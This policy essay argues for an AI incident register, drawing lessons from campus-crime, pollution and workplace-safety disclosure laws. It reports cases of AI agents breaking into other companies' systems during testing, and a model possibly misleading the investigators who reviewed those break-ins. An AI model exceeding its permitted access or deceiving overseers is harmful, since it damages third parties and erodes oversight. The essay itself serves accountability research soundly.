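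Anthropic was careful and wanted to find its incidents, but it overlooked a fourth one for about seven months. It found the incident because METR, an outside organization, was going to look at its transcripts, or records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a break-in from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

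Meta followed on 5 August, saying that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's mistake gave the model internet access (CP24, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta described the case as similar to ones that other companies had already reported. It isn't clear what prompted the disclosure. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that Meta revealed the incident, but in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) a spokesperson "confirmed" it, which may mean that reporters had asked. Meta might have carried out the kind of review Anthropic had urged six days earlier, or expected the news to come out anyway.

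Google was the last to make an admission. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that the model had entered outside systems during tests. Its reasons for confirming this are no clearer than Meta's. Three of its main competitors had already made similar admissions, so it risked much less by making its own.

These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how many developers stayed silent. Nobody outside the companies knows how many followed Anthropic's advice to search their records, or what the others would have found. The other disclosures also came in a cluster after OpenAI's, and companies may be less forthcoming about an incident that no competitor has admitted.

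A register could make this kind of search routine. When one developer reported a new type of incident, the authority could require every other developer to check for it by a set date and publish the result, even if the search found nothing. Each would also have to state how many records it had searched, so a company that hadn't looked would have to admit it or lie. A result such as "none found in 481 million transcripts" is also much more informative than no report at all.

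### Lawsuits and the Clery Act's shield

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, has warned that mandatory reporting could expose AI companies to lawsuits if people use the incident data against them. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* reports the opposite view from Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants such a database. She argues that companies that take part in safety monitoring and learn from incidents can use this in court to show that they took reasonable care.

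Congress addressed Thierer's concern in the Clery Act itself. Under 20 U.S.C. 1092(f)(14), the Act's reporting rules don't give anyone grounds to sue a college or its employees for damages. The rules also don't create a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects when deciding whether someone was negligent. And no court, agency or board may admit evidence about whether a college complied with the rules, except in a case to enforce them.

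A similar clause would answer much of Thierer's objection. It would also defeat Jeanmarie's argument, because it would exclude evidence of compliance as well as violations, so a developer that had reported every incident promptly for ten years couldn't tell a jury about that record.

Such a shield would hurt victims. Suppose a man rapes a student in a residence hall where three other students had reported rapes the year before, and the college left those reports out of its statistics. The victim can still sue the college for negligence under state law, or under Title IX, and try to prove the earlier rapes through police files and witnesses. But she can't use the college's breach of the Clery Act as evidence, even if she chose that hall because the published table showed no rapes. It is less clear whether the clause also bars the published statistics as evidence, because a figure isn't in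 itself evidence of compliance.

An AI company's victims could lose more, because the company often holds the only records. If an agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital may want to prove that the developer knew of two earlier break-ins and left them off the register. It could ask a court to order the developer to release its logs, but it would have to know what to ask for. Without evidence of the earlier break-ins, the hospital might be unable to show that the developer had been warned.

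The ban on using reporting failures in court also hasn't been enough to stop colleges from under-reporting. It was in force throughout the period of Yung's audit study, which pointed to substantial under-reporting of sexual assault. Fear of litigation may explain part of this, since colleges can still be sued over the assaults themselves.

A narrower protection would suit AI better. FDA rules let a device manufacturer file a report without admitting that its device caused the harm, and the manufacturer can later deny that it did. Air accident investigations have stronger protection. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, including their conclusions about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can still hear the facts investigators found. An AI law could likewise stop claimants from treating a report to the register as an admission of fault,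 while letting them use the dates, the model version and the number of people harmed.

The protection should cover only reports that a company files on time and in good faith. If a developer hid an incident, a later victim should be able to tell the jury so. Thierer's objection would then be an argument for reporting, because a company worried about lawsuits would be safer reporting an incident than hiding it.

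The Clery Act also exempts privileged information, such as a college's confidential communications with its lawyers. An AI register could copy that exemption, provided it stated that the underlying facts aren't privileged, as American courts generally hold.

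## Checking the figures of a company that would rather not report

California's SB 53 gives officials no systematic way to find out whether a company has reported everything it should. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, says enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Most Clery reviews start in much the same way, and Yung's audit study suggests they leave much under-reporting uncorrected.

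A regulator could look for unreported incidents instead of waiting to hear about them. The easiest way to start is to compare the company's list of incidents with one kept by someone else.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same method works for incidents. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in a year, an outside list has 25 involving the same company, and 10 appear on both. The company reported 10 of the 25 incidents that outsiders knew about, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, its 40 reports are 40% of the total, which is

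40 × 25 / 10 = 100

| | On the outside list | Not on the outside list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the company | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not reported by the company | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The figure of 45 incidents on neither list is a rough estimate. If we treat the outside list as a random sample of 25 incidents, the 95% range for the share reported is about 21% to 61%, so the total could be from about 65 to 190.

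The bigger problem is that an outside list is not a random sample. Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database over-represents high-profile cases. Companies probably lean the same way, since it is hard to leave out an incident that has been on the evening news. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low. Here is an invented case with the same 40, 25 and 10:

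| | Well-known incidents | Obscure incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Reported by the company | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| On the outside list | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| On both lists | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The formula still gives 100, but the company had 200 incidents and reported 20% of them. An analyst who can tell the well-known cases from the obscure ones should estimate each group separately. The estimates are then 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 and 24 × 15 / 2 = 180, which add up to the correct total of 200. However, the second estimate depends on only two matches and would double if there were one fewer.

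A company could also game the comparison by reporting only incidents that are already public. If it waited for 25 incidents to reach the newspapers and then filed those 25, the two lists would match and the company would seem to have reported everything. The analyst should therefore count an incident as reported only if the company filed it before the outside account appeared.

Abraham and colleagues found that automated-car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, so January 2028 would be too early to compare figures for 2027. Matching the two lists is also fiddly, because the developer might list the faulty recruitment update once while the outside list has complaints about a dozen employers. An analyst who overlooked two of the ten true matches would estimate a total of 125 incidents instead of 100.

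The outside list could draw on complaints to consumer agencies, court filings and public incident databases. Reports from deployers would be especially useful because deployers see routine faults that never make the news. Deployers would have to send these reports straight to the regulator, because the two lists aren't independent if the developer compiles its own count from the same reports. The European Union may end up with a suitable pair of lists almost by accident, because sellers of high-risk systems and developers of the underlying models usually report to different authorities.

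All this needs little more than an analyst's time, and a university or a newspaper could do it if the register named models and dates. Even when the estimate is shaky, the 15 incidents that only outsiders listed are useful, because the regulator can ask the company about each one. The company then has to explain why the incident didn't qualify or admit that it should have been reported.

### Opening the logs at random

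An incident that nobody outside the company noticed won't be on any outside list. To find it, someone has to read the company's records, which costs much more than checking a list.

Regulators should choose what to audit at random. If audits follow complaints, a company will feel safest hiding the incidents that only its staff know about, because no outsider can complain about them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could audit all of them every year and randomly select which weeks, products and log files to check.

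Suppose a company's monitors flagged 50,000 events last year and the company says none was a reportable incident. An auditor picks 200 of them at random and investigates each. A single reportable incident disproves the claim. If she finds none, the events she didn't check may still include some. When a share *q* of the flagged events are reportable incidents, the chance that her sample contains none is (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰.

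| Real incidents among 50,000 flagged events | Share | Chance that a sample of 200 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 750 | 1.5% | 95% |

If the sample contains no incidents, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the flagged events were incidents. There could still be hundreds of them. The result would be good evidence that the company isn't concealing incidents on a large scale, but almost no evidence that it isn't hiding ten.

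She can do far better by sampling where incidents are likely to be. Suppose 400 of the 50,000 alerts involved an agent connecting to a computer it had no permission to use, and all ten hidden incidents are among those 400. If she draws her 200 from them, the chance of missing all ten is less than one in 1,000.

An auditor can't find an incident by sampling records it never received. Anthropic overlooked its fourth break-in because its first search missed a whole set of transcripts, and an auditor sampling from the searched files would have missed it too. So the audit should begin by checking that the files are complete, for example by comparing the computing time the company used with the time its logs cover. Sampling flagged events also can't reveal what the monitors failed to flag, so the auditor could also sample unflagged records and send 20 realistic test complaints through the customer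 help desk to see how many reach the office that keeps the count.

The cost can now be estimated. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits, the prepaid units that OpenAI charges for running its models. The investigation took six days instead of the planned two and covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, so the credits came to about $333 per agent. If each of the 200 flagged events took as much reading as one of those agents, the sample would cost about $67,000 in credits plus the auditor's time, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

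The reading may not have been reliable. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR did much of the reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the break-in. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. An auditor should probably use another developer's model, have someone other than the audited company pay for it, and have people reread a random sample of what the model read.

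### What the Illinois audits will cover

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

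The auditor doesn't have to test whether the developer's incident reports are complete. The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which deals with the developer's published safety framework, while the duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, so an auditor should check that a procedure exists and that staff follow it, and could find an unreported incident while doing so.

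Oddly, the act holds a federal law to a higher standard than its own incident rules. A developer may comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois rules only if, among other conditions, the federal law requires independent audits of "critical safety incident reporting". This may just be loose drafting, but it suggests that an easy fix would be to extend the state's own audit to section 15.

The state may not see everything the auditor finds, because the developer decides what to redact, within the limits the act sets, before publishing the report and sending the redacted version to officials. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted copy. The act does exempt unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials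 to obtain some. A register would need to give the regulator a clear right to the unredacted report, because an auditor's list of omitted incidents is of little use if the company can redact it.

### People who already know

Employees can tell a regulator things that an audit might take years to uncover, for example, that a manager reclassified a break-in as a "test anomaly" or that someone deleted the logs in March. They are also the best source on deliberate concealment, which usually involves several people, but they can't report what nobody at the company has noticed.

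Sources disagree about how well SB 53 protects whistleblowers. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported in December 2025 that late amendments had narrowed protection to employees in critical safety roles, excluding thousands of other staff. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, interprets the law more broadly. California's general labour code already protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. Failing to report a critical safety incident is now a violation, so on this reading an accountant who reports a hidden incident is protected, just as a safety engineer would be. Only the extra protection for employees who report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken is limited to staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.

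LawAI's reading looks right for hidden incidents, because the general code still applies. But whether that code protects a whistleblower depends partly on what the company had to report. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and nobody gets hurt, SB 53 probably doesn't require a report, so an employee who tells the state about it isn't exposing a breach of SB 53. To be protected, she would need to believe the company had broken some other law, or be on the safety staff and think a catastrophe was possible. A register that had to list every unauthorised entry would automatically extend the protection to her, because leaving out the break-in would be illegal.

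The critics have a stronger objection about contractors. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amendment removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. LawAI points out that frontier companies often use contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, and that outside evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation either. The people who do this work are the most likely to see a model escape from a test. According to the Public Press, federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways cover contractors as well as employees.

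Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly and expose trade secrets. That risk is real when whistleblowers go to newspapers, but much smaller when they go to officials who must keep the material confidential. A register could protect contractors who report to the regulator and leave press disclosures to other laws.

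The state's fine for retaliation is also low. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, although an employee can also sue for damages. In many AI companies, the bigger threat to employees is losing their shares. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice that year, but SB 53 doesn't address it.

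Paying whistleblowers would help offset these risks. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has been able to give a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a case, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023. Its rules also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the SEC.

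California couldn't simply copy the SEC's reward scheme. Under SB 53's $1 million limit, the fine for a single hidden incident could never exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, the reward would be at most $300,000, and a senior researcher might be risking many times that in shares. The same percentages of a €600 million fine, the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, would give a reward of between €60 million and €180 million. An American register would need either larger fines or a fund that pays a decent minimum reward regardless of the fine.

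Large rewards would bring officials a lot of worthless tips, and an employee might delay reporting a small incident in the hope that it would grow and earn a larger reward. The SEC can reduce an award when someone delays unreasonably, and an AI regulator should be able to do the same. The regulator should pay only for specific information that it didn't already have.

### Making it cheaper to own up

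Audits and whistleblowers raise an offender's risk of being caught. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, shows how a state can also use that risk to get offenders to report themselves.

Suppose a company has missed a reporting deadline. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, so its expected fine is $2 million. If the state offers a fixed fine of $2 million to any company that confesses before it is caught, confessing is no worse on average than hiding, and a company that dislikes risk will prefer it. If the fixed fine is slightly less than $2 million, every company in this position should prefer to confess. The law still deters missed deadlines about as well as before, because missing one costs about $2 million on average whether or not the company confesses.

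The state gains because it no longer has to investigate the companies that confess. Suppose it oversees 100 companies and gives each a 20% chance of an audit. At $400,000 each, the 20 audits cost $8 million. If 60 companies confess, the state can keep the same 20% chance for the other 40 with 8 audits, which cost $3.2 million. It saves $4.8 million without making it safer for companies to hide incidents.

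In general, the fine for a late report has to be less than *p* times the fine for an omitted one. If the regulator catches one omission in five, the fine for omission must be more than five times as large. If it catches one in 20, it must be more than 20 times as large. California and Illinois instead let the severity of the violation determine the fine, up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois. Neither sets a separate, lower fine for reporting late. A register could use a scale like this:

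| What the company does | Fine |
|---|---|
| Reports on time | None |
| Reports late, before anyone asks | $500,000 |
| Leaves the incident out, and someone else finds it | $10 million |
| Leaves it out and destroys the records | $50 million |

With these figures, a company that admits an ordinary omission expects to pay less than one that stays silent, as long as the chance of being caught is above 5%. The late fine should rise with the delay, or companies would put off reporting until it suited them. The discount should end once the regulator announces an audit or asks about the incident, or a company could hide everything and confess when the auditors arrived.

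The example leaves out how customers would react to a cover-up, which may matter more than the fines. For the developer that would lose a $20 million contract by publishing a break-in, confessing late now costs $20.5 million. If customers would withdraw $100 million of business after a cover-up, hiding the break-in carries a 20% chance of losing $110 million in business and fines, an expected cost of $22 million, so the developer should still confess. If they would withdraw only the same $20 million, the expected cost of hiding falls to $6 million, and the fine for omission would have to exceed $82.5 million to make confessing the better choice. Reducing the fine for companies that confess can't make up for penalties that are too small, which is another reason to tie the largest fines to revenue.

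Two policy groups have proposed similar measures. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) combines penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting with safe harbours, which protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends trying out safe harbours for candid, early reports and setting rules on which data developers must preserve. The penalties need those rules, because a company that may legally delete its logs after a week can bring *p* close to zero by doing so. Any safe harbour should protect a company from liability for reporting late, but not for the harm itself, so that a hospital can still sue over the break-in.

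### A name at the bottom

Requiring executives to sign for their company's figures would cost even less. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

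A signature can uncover problems only indirectly, by giving one powerful person a reason to ask awkward questions before the figures go out. It also makes it harder for her to say afterwards that incident reports were somebody else's job. Executives who have to certify accounts often make their subordinates sign statements too, so the subordinates face the same questions. If the head of an AI company had to sign for its incident count, she might likewise want written statements from security, customer support and the testing teams.

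The weakness is that prosecutors have to prove what the signatory knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy said they had kept it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

An AI company's certificate should therefore describe work that an auditor can check. If an executive only has to certify that a list is complete "to my knowledge", she has a reason to know very little. It would be better for her to certify which records staff searched, how many alerts still await review, how many deployers failed to reply, and that she knows of no omitted incident. If staff never searched those records, the certificate is false regardless of what she knew about the incidents.

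The chief executive and the head of safety should both sign the company's figures. If the head of safety signed alone, she could take the blame for figures that the sales department had kept from her. Illinois requires only the lead auditor to sign the audit report, and no one at the developer has to certify the incident reports. A college president who signs the student aid agreement promises to follow the rules in future but does not certify that this year's table is complete.

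### Who would do the checking

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out how California could put SB 53 into practice. Under the "trust but verify" approach, which comes from the state's 2025 policy report, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify what they say. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests that verification is less developed than company disclosure.

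Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic. A member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the state office badly needs people who understand the subject. But if the same few experts write the rules, enforce them and work for the companies, an auditor may be reluctant to offend a likely future employer. Barring auditors from joining a company for two years after they audit it would help, though it would also deter some good people from auditing.

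Who picks and pays the auditor probably matters even more. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the legal limit. AI auditors have the same incentive to please the client, although a model's misconduct is harder to measure than smoke.

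Illinois already has a way to copy this. Each large developer has to pay its share of the cost of administering the act, so the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors.

The work also requires people who can recognise an intrusion from agents' logs, design the samples, and interview staff who may not want to talk. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but doesn't mention statistics or investigation. LawAI adds that California's emergency office and attorney general need their own specialists to assess what they receive.

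California has begun to build a supply of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An early version would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care, but the final version dropped this. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that a related measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An analyst quoted there called the legislation a first step towards audit requirements. Being registered, independent and highly skilled does not yet give a Californian auditor the right to see a developer's logs.

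The European Union has gone further on access. TNW reports that the EU appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. The panel can trigger the Commission's powers to investigate by issuing an alert about a general-purpose model, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Neither power depends on a complaint, so the panel could ask for the records behind a report of zero incidents simply because zero seemed unlikely.

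## Whether publishing the figures changes what organisations do

Even accurate figures make people safer only if someone acts on them. The Clery Act relies on applicants or parents reading the figures a college publishes and doing something as a result, and on the college responding by making the campus safer. For colleges, the readers' part in this seems to be the least reliable.

### Who reads the Clery reports

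Most of the evidence comes from surveys that Steven Janosik of Virginia Tech ran with colleagues in the early 2000s. *The Impact of the Clery Campus Crime Disclosure Act on Student Behavior* (Janosik and Gehring, 2003) reports a survey of students at 305 colleges across the United States. *Parents' Views on the Clery Act and Campus Safety* (Janosik, 2004) reports a survey of parents of new students at one large university.

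| | Students | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires returned | 3,866 of 9,150 | 435 of 450 |
| Knew of the Act | 27% | 26% |
| Had read the annual report | 22% | 15% |
| Crime figures influenced the choice of college | 8% | 6% |

Neither sample is ideal. Administrators volunteered their colleges for the student survey, and community colleges supplied 13% of the replies but had 38% of the students the Act covered. The parents were attending an orientation day at a university they had already settled on, so their survey left out anyone put off by the university's crime figures. The surveys are also more than 20 years old, and crime figures are easier to find now.

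Janosik concluded that the Act had been ineffective as a way of helping families choose a college. That may be a little harsh, because a college can have reason to care about its figures even if not every applicant reads them. If 8% of a class of 1,000 took crime into account, that is 80 students, and losing 20 of them would be expensive. But the survey didn't measure whether the figures put these students off or reassured them, and some may have been reassured.

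Most students probably had little reason to look at the figures, since 89% felt safe on campus. Parents with a recent reason to worry paid more attention. The figures influenced 11% of those with a crime victim in the immediate family, compared with 4% of other parents.

Students were much more likely to read something short and recent. In the national survey, 60% had read flyers, news articles or other reports about campus crime, and 41% said that such material or crime prevention programmes had changed how they protected themselves. The figure was 52% for women and 25% for men. These are students' own accounts, but they suggest that notices about recent crimes are more useful than annual statistics. *The Clery Act* (Van Vliet, 2020), a literature review for the Clery Center, also describes a study in which students mostly responded quickly and effectively to emergency alerts.

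### What changed inside the colleges

Publishing the figures might still change what a college does even if few people read them, because someone has to collect them first. A police chief who must count burglaries by location may notice that most of them happen in one building.

Campus officials credit the Act with some changes in what their institutions do. *The Clery Act* (Gregory and Janosik, 2002) describes a survey of campus police to which 371 of 944 departments replied. About 43% said the Act had led to better police procedures and policies. Only 10% credited it with reducing crime, and 90% thought the annual reports had not changed students' behaviour. Van Vliet summarises a later survey of 327 senior student affairs officers, in which 65% said the Act had improved how campus police reported crime and 40% said it had improved crime awareness programmes.

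These officials were partly judging their own work and had some reason to be generous, which makes it more significant that so few of them claimed the most important result.

### Why nobody can say whether crime fell

No study appears to show that the Act reduced campus crime. *Exploring the Impact of Clery Sexual Assault Timely Warnings on a Campus Community* (2025) notes that rates of sexual violence at colleges have not declined since the law began.

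The Act's effect on other crimes is harder to assess, because crime was falling almost everywhere. The national rate of violent crime dropped by nearly half between 1991 and 2010, so campus crime would probably have fallen without the Act. To isolate its effect, a researcher would need similar colleges that didn't have to publish, but there are hardly any, because the Act covered every college in the student aid programmes at once. The researcher would also need reliable figures from before 1990, which Congress found were missing.

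The most reliable counts, such as those for murder, are too small to show whether the Act affects crime. Murders on campus fell from 24 in 1998 to 11 in 1999, then rose to 16 in 2000, and neither change can reasonably be attributed to the Act. Larger counts, such as those for rape, depend heavily on how many victims come forward and how carefully the college records crimes.

Surveys of victims avoid that problem but have others. Van Vliet contrasts a 1987 study, in which 53.7% of female students had experienced some form of sexual victimisation, with a 2015 survey, in which 33.1% of female final-year students had experienced nonconsensual sexual contact since enrolling. The earlier study asked about everything since the age of 14, so the lower figure in 2015 may not reflect an improvement.

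An AI incident register would present the same difficulty. If every developer joined on the same day, while models and safeguards were changing every few months, no one could tell what the register had achieved. A legislature could make its effect easier to measure by phasing it in, for example by starting with one kind of product and adding the others a year later.

### Factories that had to publish their pollution

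The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known test of whether disclosure changes what companies do. A 1986 law requires American factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each factory. Like the original Clery Act, the law requires organisations to report figures but sets no limit on how high those figures can be.

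Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005). The EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a further drop of 54% between 1998 and 2023. More than 21,000 facilities now report, according to the EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*.

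Investors seemed to be one reason companies cut their emissions after the EPA published the figures. The economist James Hamilton found that the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the figures first came out in 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

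Bui pointed out a flaw in the share-price studies. The EPA published every company's figures on the same day, but the studies treated each company's fall as separate evidence. If oil prices drop that morning, 20 oil companies' shares will fall together, and counting them as 20 independent results can make a coincidence look like a reaction to the figures. When she corrected for this, she found no significant fall in oil companies' shares. Her correction covered only that industry, and *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* suggests that reactions vary by industry, since investors punished chemical companies for higher emissions but not electricity companies.

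Bui also had another explanation for the cleaner refineries, which was that they were already subject to limits on other air pollutants, and the measures that reduced those pollutants reduced toxic ones too. Refineries also released less in states that had set their own targets for cutting toxic pollution. She concluded that disclosure had probably helped, but mostly because state and local governments used the figures to regulate more strictly.

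This account of disclosure is less favourable, but it is encouraging for an AI register because ordinary people would not have to study the tables if officials did. It also means a register would be a poor substitute for safety rules, since much of its value might come from helping officials write them.

The average also hides differences between factories. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large companies reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones. Similarly, an AI company could eliminate hundreds of trivial faults while its agents kept breaking into other people's systems. The register should therefore show serious incidents separately, so a company can't improve its main figure by fixing only the easy faults.

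### Reductions that may have existed only on paper

Factories estimate their own releases, and nobody checks most of the estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show a matching drop.

The researchers also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of naturally occurring figures, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is close to

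log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and people who make up numbers tend to miss it. The monitors' readings followed a pattern of this kind, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. Neither test proves fraud. A monitor may pick up pollution from somewhere else, and an engineer who rounds her estimates can disturb the first digits quite innocently.

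Later work is more reassuring about the accuracy of self-reported data. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures had become more accurate. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) found that total releases at 7,684 sites fitted Benford's law, and treats this as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread.

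That last conclusion goes too far. The study tested each site's total, which could hide a problem with a single chemical. Multiplying every figure by the same number also doesn't change how well the figures fit Benford's law, so the test would miss it if every factory reported exactly half of what it released. The test can catch invented numbers, but it can't catch consistent under-reporting, which is the bigger worry with both colleges and AI companies.

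Errors can also make an organisation look worse than it is. The inventory showed a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland. The news organisation ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate but, in the reporter's words, "None of it was true." A register that journalists will use needs a quick way to correct mistakes, and the correction should be as easy to find as the original entry.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

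In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson found much clearer evidence that publicity can change behaviour. He studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects American workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, typically $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region.

OSHA issued press releases about fines above a cutoff, which let Johnson make a fair comparison. An employer fined $41,000 is probably about as careless as one fined $39,000, but where the cutoff was $40,000, only the first got a press release. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the same industry near each of them. Where OSHA had issued a press release, inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at workplaces within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. He estimated that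 OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

The effect weakened with distance, so the 73% figure doesn't apply to the whole country. Employers seem to have worried mainly about their own workers, who could read the local paper and demand safer conditions. Workers have an obvious interest in whether the machines near them have guards, while few shoppers choose a product by the maker's safety record.

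Frontier developers have no neighbours in this sense, but they are so few that each watches the others closely. Anthropic started to search its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in. AI companies' staff might also respond to bad publicity as factory workers did, since a skilled researcher can easily find another job.

Unlike Clery tables, OSHA's press releases reported what inspectors had found, so an employer couldn't avoid one by keeping quiet. If an AI authority issued a press release about every incident that a company reported, it would shame companies for being honest. It would do better to enter those incidents in the register and issue press releases only about companies that hid an incident or ignored a known danger.

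### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compare many disclosure laws and argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who read the information and the organisations that provide it. Readers need to care about the information, get it when and where they make a choice, understand it, and have a real alternative. The organisation then has to notice that people are choosing differently and be able to respond by reducing the danger.

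The hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants display at the entrance are often cited as an example of disclosure changing what businesses do. Customers see the grade while deciding where to eat and can easily go elsewhere. Owners notice when customers leave, and they know that a cleaner kitchen would raise the grade. An early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no good evidence of a fall.

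The Clery report meets few of the conditions under which publishing figures changes what organisations do. Colleges send it each autumn to students who have already enrolled, and it can run to more than a hundred pages. A low number may mean that few crimes happened or that few were reported. A college that notices applicants' concern about crime can fix its locks, but it can also lower its figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes.

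An AI register would do no better with most ordinary users. Someone who wants help with a letter won't look up incident rates first. But other readers have decisions to make for which the figures would be useful:

| Reader | Decision | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital or other large customer | Whose agents to allow into its network | Break-ins by model and version |
| An insurer | What to charge, and what to exclude | Several years of incidents, with usage and the cost of the harm |
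| An investor | Whether to hold the company's shares | Serious incidents, soon after they happen |
| A journalist | What to investigate | Names, dates and corrections |
| A regulator | Where to inspect and which rules to change | Causes, and faults shared by several companies |

Large customers are probably the most promising audience for the figures. They employ people to compare suppliers, sign contracts worth enough to justify the effort, and can tell a developer exactly why it lost the sale. A hospital could also refer to the register in its contract, for example by reserving the right to end the contract if the developer hides an incident.

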